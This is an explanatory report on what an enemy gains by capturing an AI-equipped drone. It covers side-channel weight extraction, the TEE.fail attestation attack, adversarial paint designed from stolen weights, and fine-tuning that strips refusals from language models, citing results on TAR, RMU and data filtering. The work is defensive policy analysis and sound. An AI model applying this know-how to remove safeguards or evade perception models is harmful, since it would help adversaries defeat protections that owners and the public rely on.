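Even on the Nano, extracting a whole model would be a huge job. Recording the emissions took 10 days, and preparing the recordings took another day or two. The researchers then needed about six minutes of computing for each weight. At that rate, one computer would need about 57 years to extract a model with five million weights. The work is easy to split among computers, so a hundred could finish in seven months and a thousand in three weeks. The researchers wrote that they lacked the resources for a complete extraction, but that a state or a rich company would have them.

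That estimate assumes that the rest of the model is no harder to read than the first two layers. The researchers also filled their test model with random numbers instead of trained weights. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026) calls this kind of extraction "harder than you think" and notes that nobody had yet recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from a device in the field.

The same work compares a model with AES, a standard cipher. In the terms used for a model, the attack on AES has one layer and 16 weights, one for each byte of the key. A captor who faces encrypted weights would therefore do better to attack the key, because recovering those 16 values lets him decrypt millions of weights at once. An owner who encrypts the weights has to protect the decryption step at least as carefully as the model.

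A captor has more room for error when stealing a model's weights than when stealing a key, which decrypts nothing if one bit is wrong. A model with a few slightly wrong weights may perform almost as well as the original, and a close imitation may be all the captor needs to build a countermeasure.

Researchers are also trying larger targets. *Kraken* (2026) targets the weights in the type of layer that language models use, and studies a GPU's radio emissions both close up and from a distance. Measuring from a distance doesn't help someone who already has the drone, but it could help an enemy who can get near a command post but not inside it.

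Side-channel attacks require a working processor, so a crash that breaks the processor prevents them. But a memory chip may survive the same crash, and if the weights on it are unencrypted, a laboratory may still be able to read them.

Horvath and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia, which acknowledged them and recommended that users follow its guidelines for preventing physical access and information leakage. The advice is reasonable for a factory robot, but a drone's owner can't follow it once the drone is captured. Designers can shield the chip, add noise, or shuffle the order of the calculations to make the emissions harder to interpret. Some of these measures slow the model down, and Horvath and colleagues considered protecting such systems an open problem.

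### Attacks on protected server memory

Larger models often run on servers, and Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell their strongest trusted execution environments for servers. Cloud customers use these environments to keep data private from the company that owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on them that works on servers with DDR5, the current type of memory.

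The researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000, but this team built theirs from ordinary parts for under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared weeks earlier and worked on older memory.

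The weakness was in how the chips encrypted data. SC Media reports that the method was deterministic, so the same data in the same place always produced the same scrambled result. An observer could therefore tell when a value repeated without being able to read it, and the researchers used such patterns to recover secret keys.

Some of these were attestation keys, which a server uses to prove to a remote customer that its protection is switched on. With a stolen key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The researchers showed that this also undermined Nvidia's protection for AI work on its GPUs. An owner who sent a model's weights only to machines that passed the check might still send them to the attacker.

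Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem, according to SC Media. SecurityWeek notes that the attack requires physical access to the server. Most servers are in guarded buildings, so the decision is easier to defend for ordinary customers than it would be for an army running a large model in a vehicle near the front.

The attack does not transfer directly to a small drone. Its computer uses different chips, and the memory may be soldered to the board, which would make it harder to insert a device. But the result weakens the assumption, made in *MirageNet* and elsewhere, that nobody can see inside the protected area. The attack worked on up-to-date chips from companies with large security teams, and it cost less than a few weeks' use of a LUCAS satellite terminal.

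### Building a countermeasure from the stolen model

A captor who has the weights can design inputs that make the model give the wrong answer. Sun and colleagues listed this as one of the main dangers of a stolen model. Someone who has a face-recognition model, for example, can look for images that get past it. A drone's model takes in images from its camera, so a captor might paint a truck so that the model fails to recognise it.

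A very small model shows why the weights help. Suppose it takes the brightness of three patches of a vehicle, each between 0 and 1. It multiplies these values by the weights 4, 1 and −3, adds the results, and reports a truck if the total is above 2. A truck with brightness values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 scores 3.2 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 3.1, so the model classifies it as a truck.

A captor who knows the weights knows to darken the first patch and lighten the third. If he changes each by 0.2, the score falls to 2.4 + 0.5 − 1.2 = 1.7, and the model misses the truck. If he didn't know the weights, he might do the same total amount of repainting by darkening the second patch by 0.4, but the score would be 2.7 and the drone would still attack.

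A real perception model has millions of weights and does much more than add, but a computer can still calculate how much each part of the image affects the result. The captor can also test his designs in private. Without the model, he would have to test them by putting painted trucks in front of enemy drones and counting how many survived. If the model takes a twentieth of a second per image, one computer can test 1.7 million images a day.

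He can use the same knowledge to attract drones. A plywood shape with the right markings might score higher than a real truck, so that the enemy wastes its weapons on decoys. The list of targets in the Molniya's code could help Ukraine even without such calculations. Defenders who know that a drone looks for propane tanks can cover the tanks or move them.

Painted patterns that fool a model on a computer often fail outdoors, where they have to work in changing light, from many angles and distances, and under mud. Researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with printed stickers, including from a moving car, but a car approaches a sign from a predictable direction. A drone may come from any side, and the truck may fill only a few dozen pixels of its camera image until the last seconds. The drone may also combine the camera with an infrared sensor, which ordinary paint might not fool. Success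 rates from road signs are therefore a poor guide to how well a painted truck would survive, and no public test on a captured military model gives a better estimate.

A painted pattern can help protect a truck even if it sometimes fails to fool the model. Suppose it works in 80 percent of attacks, and ten drones attack one truck. If each drone's chance of being fooled were independent, the chance that at least one would recognise the truck would be about 89 percent, and the pattern would be nearly useless. But drones with identical weights that approach from the same side in the same light will tend to make the same mistake. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is only 20 percent. A fleet that runs a single model therefore loses much of the benefit of attacking in large numbers.

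The owner could reduce this risk by loading different models onto different drones. A pattern designed to fool one model might not fool the others, and a single capture would expose only part of the fleet. But the owner would have to pay to train and test each model separately, and the drones' behaviour would be harder to predict.

### How much an update helps

A countermeasure may still work after the model is replaced, because an input designed to fool one model often fools another trained on similar data, though less reliably. If engineers retrain the same structure on the same pictures, the new model may rely on many of the same visual clues. Adding pictures of painted trucks would work better, but engineers need to know what the captor is painting. Otherwise, they can use the captor's likely methods to generate patterns against their own model, then train it on the results. This helps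 most if the captor uses similar methods.

An update also has to reach the drones. The Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so nobody could have changed their software after launch. A technician may have to connect each stored drone to a computer. The owner also has to test the new model, because a hurried update could make the drones miss ordinary trucks, which is what the captor wants.

The useful life of a stolen model depends on how quickly the owner can do all this. Suppose a new model reaches the whole fleet every two months. If the captor has to extract the weights through side channels and has a hundred computers, his model will be three versions out of date after the seven months of calculation. With a thousand computers, he would finish in about five weeks, including the time to record and prepare the measurements, and have a few weeks to use the model. If the weights are unencrypted,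 he can start designing his paint the same day.

Frequent losses make updates less effective, because each newly captured drone may contain the latest version of the model. An army that loses a few drones intact every week would have to assume that the enemy always has a recent copy.

A captor who has copied the model's weights can keep running the model, or retrain it for his own drones, even after the owner has replaced the weights everywhere else.

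## Retraining a captured AI model for the captor's use

Retraining a copied model for the captor's own drones alters it, and alteration is the third harm listed in the Pentagon's anti-tamper directive. The captor can use fine-tuning, which means training the model further so that its weights change slightly. He can do this on his own computers without having to fly the captured drone, whereas altering the aircraft itself requires repairing it and replacing its software.

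Designers can make the software on the drone harder to change. Many computers run only software that carries the owner's digital signature, a code that nobody can produce without a secret key. A captured Plover with this check would not start with an altered model. If a captured drone were returned, as China returned the underwater glider it seized in 2016, the owner could also use the signature to look for changes to its software. But the check protects only the computer that performs it. A captor with a copy of the weights can run an altered version on its own computer, so any remaining obstacle has to be in the weights themselves.

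### Perception models

Developers train many language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to refuse dangerous requests. Perception models usually have no such safeguard and label whatever the camera records, whoever is using them. The Plover's recognition software has no refusals for a captor to remove.

The captured model has learned to find the captor's own trucks, but the captor wants it to find the owner's. Fine-tuning can change this with little computation because most of what a perception model learns is general. In a model with five million weights, for example, a last layer that turns 1,280 visual features into scores for ten types of vehicle has 12,800 weights, about a quarter of one percent of the total. The captor can retrain only that layer and keep everything else the model has learned about recognising vehicles from the air.

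A captor may gain little from retraining a captured model, because he could start with a free perception model from the internet instead. The captured model is worth more mainly if its original owner trained it on data the captor lacks, such as years of infrared video.

Researchers have tried to make image models resist this kind of reuse. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), a paper mainly about language models, mentions another team's attempt with small models that sort images into categories. On a drone, such a defence would have to stop the captor from training the model to recognise new vehicles, but the owner also needs to do this. The owner could train an unprotected master copy in a guarded building and add the defence to each new version before loading it onto the drones, but this would slow every update.

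Tamirisa and colleagues also assume that an attacker will not spend a large share of what the original training cost, because for that money the attacker could train a new model without safeguards. This assumption is reasonable for a large language model but doubtful for a small perception model, which a state could train from scratch if it had the training images.

### Why refusals are cheap to remove

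A language model learns in two main stages. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, from which it acquires facts and skills. They then train it on far fewer examples to behave well, which includes refusing some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon. The second stage mostly affects when the model uses its knowledge, rather than removing the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who compared the result to a "wrapper" around the model's abilities. A captor who can undo the second stage therefore doesn't have to teach the model biology.

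Researchers measure how long retraining takes in steps, each a small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps, and often sooner. The longest attacks they ran, on models with 6.9 billion weights, took about 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two high-end Nvidia processors. At that pace, 500 steps take less than an hour. The full 10,000 steps used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training.

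An army might keep a language model on a server at a forward command post to summarise reports or draft plans. If an enemy captured the server and extracted the weights, they could probably remove the model's refusals in a day. But they could do the same with an open-weight model, which anyone can download because its developer has published the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open-weight models tended to lag only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. The captured model would therefore be at most some months ahead of one the enemy could download, unless the army had also trained it on its own documents. In that case the documents might be the greater loss, and the enemy might be able to extract some of their contents without any fine-tuning.

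### Training a safeguard to survive fine-tuning

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to give a language model safeguards that an attacker could not easily remove. Their method, TAR, simulates the attack during training. The training software fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would and measures how much dangerous knowledge the copy has regained. It then adjusts the original so that the next attacked copy will regain less, while a second measure penalises any loss of ordinary ability. The software repeats this cycle hundreds of times.

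The researchers tested TAR on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion weights. They used multiple-choice questions about biology that an expert in biological weapons would know. Each question had four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. The table compares TAR with an undefended model and with RMU, an earlier method for suppressing knowledge.

| Percent correct | Dangerous biology, before attack | Dangerous biology, average after 26 attacks | General knowledge, before attack |
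|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 64.9 | 65.8 |
| TAR | 28.1 | 35.2 | 54.7 |

The earlier method looked almost as good as TAR until someone attacked it. TAR's result is an average that hides differences between attacks, and a captor needs only one attack that works. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by more than 12 points, which a buyer would notice in the first accuracy test. It helped less with refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers still succeeded about 64 percent of the time, compared with about 73 percent for a model with ordinary refusal training.

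Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), from Princeton and Google, soon re-examined TAR and one other defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the original tests could make both defences fail. In some cases, repeating the same attack a few times left the model protected by the other defence almost as harmful as an unprotected one. They accept that such defences may still increase the resources an attacker needs. Their main criticism is that the published tests overstated the defences' durability.

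Qi and colleagues suggest that developers should make narrower claims, like those for household safes. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The Pentagon takes a similar approach to anti-tamper protection, which has to delay a captor for a stated time.

But a rating in hours would be harder to trust for weights than for a safe or a chip. A captor who ruins the processor in his only wreck has to wait for another drone, but once he has the weights on his own disk, he can make a thousand copies, attack each one differently and keep whichever works best. He can also use AI for the engineering. An overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that a capable AI assistant largely reduces tamper resistance to a question of how much the attacker has to spend.

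More recent tests have also found these defences weak. *TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) applies a standard set of tests to 21 open-weight language models, some with added defences, covering nine kinds of tampering. It tries many settings for each attack on each model, which answers the objection that earlier evaluations were too easy. Defences that developers added after the main training largely failed. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that fine-tuning is not the only threat, because people who run a model on their own machines may not need to change its weights at all.

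### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which software had removed material related to biological weapons. The software flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest version discarded all the flagged documents, about 8 percent of the main training text. A gentler version used a small AI model to review some of them and put the harmless ones back. This review took less than one percent of the computing needed for training.

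The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology papers, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly eroded one of the safeguards that developers add later.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, because anyone who can run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training material. The biology papers and test questions in their experiments came from a project that had cost more than $200,000. That sum might stop a small terrorist group, but a government that captures drones could easily afford it, since it is the price of about six LUCAS drones.

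A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied with a question. A second safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. The experiments covered only one subject and used fairly weak models and multiple-choice questions, so they do not show how well filtering would work in a leading model.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique, but not to be abusive or go along with a harmful request. Many of the limits an army might want on a weapon concern behaviour. Removing every picture of an ambulance from a drone's training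 data would not make the drone spare ambulances, and might make it mistake them for trucks.

### How this compares with leaving parts out of an aircraft

A filtered model is like an aircraft built without a secret radar, in that a captor cannot extract what was left out. Filtering seems to reduce a model's performance only slightly, however, whereas an aircraft without its best radar detects less.

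However, the captor can fill gaps in a model more easily than he can replace a missing radar. He needs only the text that was left out of its training, which a government may already have, whereas he would have to build or buy the radar, with all the manufacturing problems that China and Iran faced. Designers can also confirm that a radar is absent by checking a parts list, but nobody can list everything a model has learned from hundreds of billions of words. They can only test the model, and their questions may miss some of what it knows.

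Leaving something out of a model's training also works only if the owner can do without it. A planning assistant doesn't need to know how to grow a virus. But the Plover's recognition software exists to recognise vehicles, so training it without images of trucks would make it safe to lose but would also stop it from doing its job.

An army can store some sensitive knowledge outside the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could run a filtered model and give only trusted users access to a database of the material that was filtered out. An army could similarly put a filtered model at the front and keep its secret documents on a server far behind the lines. An enemy who captured the front-line computer would get the model but not the documents. However, the model would depend on a link that the enemy can jam, as a Plover does when it sends plain video to a ground station.

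### What US law requires

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual law on defence policy, took effect on December 18, 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for all its AI. The policy must cover the whole life cycle of a system and address threats including model tampering and model extraction. The Pentagon also had to review its existing practices and report any gaps to Congress by August 31, 2026.

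U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys, and then to make contractors follow them. The framework must cover tampering and theft, and the definition of what it protects includes model weights. The strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of the government's national security computer systems.

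Neither section mentions the capture of a device in the field, but the wording is broad enough to include it, since capturing a drone is a kind of theft and retraining its model is a kind of tampering. "Model extraction" usually means reconstructing a model from its answers, but it could also cover copying the weights from a chip. The Pentagon could therefore write rules for captured drones under either section, but it could also comply without them.

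Some details of section 1513 suggest that it focuses on protecting networks and buildings. It imposes duties on companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon, while the people who lose drones are usually soldiers. The section would still cover a company that develops a drone's software, so a contract could require that company to encrypt the weights. The framework must also give priority to the most capable AI systems that hackers would most want. A small perception model would be a low priority, although an enemy is much more likely to physically capture one than a large model in a guarded data centre.

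The emphasis on networks is partly justified, because a hacker who gets into a contractor's computers might copy every version of a model, along with the training data, and the owner might never find out. Someone who captures a drone gets only one version, and the owner usually knows the drone is missing.

The Pentagon's older anti-tamper rules could fill the gap for captured drones, because they cover alteration and include software. But they apply only if the program manager decides the model is critical program information. An ordinary commercial language model might not qualify, since an enemy can buy something similar. If a captor removed the model's refusals and used it to help develop a biological weapon, the harm could be enormous, but the definition covers only the loss of a US military advantage.

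### How far the Pentagon has got

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. *CMMC for AI?*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the Pentagon only had to send Congress a status update by June 16, 2026. That date had passed by summer, as *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, pointed out. The law does not require the Pentagon to publish the update, or the policy and report under section 1512, so the public may not learn what they contain.

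Congress wanted the framework to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme that checks whether defence contractors protect their computer systems. On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the programme's next phase, due to begin in November. Executives had warned that the rule was driving small suppliers out of military work (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*). SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports an estimate that small businesses would have to spend more than $7 billion. A task force had 60 days to recommend changes, and in early September the department was still reviewing industry comments (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*).

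Officials said they wanted to reduce bureaucracy and keep suppliers, not weaken security. Contractors still have to meet an existing federal standard. The suspension has little direct effect on captured drones, because the programme concerns contractors' own systems. But it could delay the AI framework, since the Pentagon would be extending a programme it is also rewriting.

### Do buyers care more about accuracy than tampering?

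Published criticism of the Pentagon's priorities mostly concerns speed. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, doubt that the Pentagon will give serious attention to tampering unless Congress keeps pressing. They contrast section 1513 with a strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins" and accepted imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite behave as intended, as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. Courtney, in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, writes that program managers face both an "unambiguous mandate for wartime speeds" and binding security requirements.

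Congress told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against how much it slows AI down. That is sensible, but a manager can measure the delay much more easily than the benefit, as with anti-tamper protection on other weapons.

The Pentagon is also creating a standard framework for assessing its AI models, under another section of the same law. The assessment must cover security as well as performance, but Basumallik and colleagues note that its security requirements refer to FedRAMP, a federal programme for approving cloud services. A drone that has lost its radio link runs its model on board, without the cloud. The Pentagon has until June 2027 to finish the framework and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Software on thousands of expendable drones might have fewer users than that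 if a small unit launched them all.

Other parts of the law suggest that buyers care about more than accuracy. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a section that bars the Pentagon from eliminating certain red teams, groups of specialists who attack its systems during testing, without first giving Congress a certification. Another section requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. These measures show that Congress takes attacks seriously, though a red team that breaks in through a network may never test a drone by taking it apart.

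Civilian developers may be overlooking a similar risk. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents tools for measuring what open-weight models can do without their safeguards, found little public evidence that leading developers test this rigorously. They have less excuse than the Pentagon, because they publish the weights themselves and know that other people will have them.

None of this evidence measures how much of either kind of testing military buyers do. Low spending on tamper tests could also be reasonable for a small perception model that any capable enemy could train independently. It would be harder to justify for a model trained on secret data, or for one whose refusals are the main safeguard against misuse.

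A House Armed Services Committee draft of the fiscal 2027 law would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but also a separate framework for deploying AI models rapidly. If the reporting programme becomes law and covers drones lost with a model on board, the Pentagon would at least know how many models its enemies might be retraining.
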